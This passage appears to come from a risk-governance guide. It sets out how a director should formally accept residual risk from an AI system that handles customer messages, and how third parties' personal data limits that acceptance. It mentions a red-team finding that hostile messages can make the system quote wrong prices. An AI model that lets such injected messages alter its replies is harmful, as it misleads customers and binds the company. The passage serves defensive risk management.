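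The acceptance should be specific enough that the director could refuse it. It might state that a hostile message could still put a wrong price in a reply, that staff confirm any order above $5,000 before it binds the company, and that testers found two such messages in 160 hours. It should expire after six months, or earlier if an event in the retest table occurs.

The director can accept losses to the company, but cannot waive its legal duties or accept harm on behalf of other people. If the product folder contained customers' personal data, those customers would bear part of the loss without having agreed to it. The company would then need stronger evidence that the system is secure enough than it needs when only its own prices are at risk, or it could remove the data from the folder.
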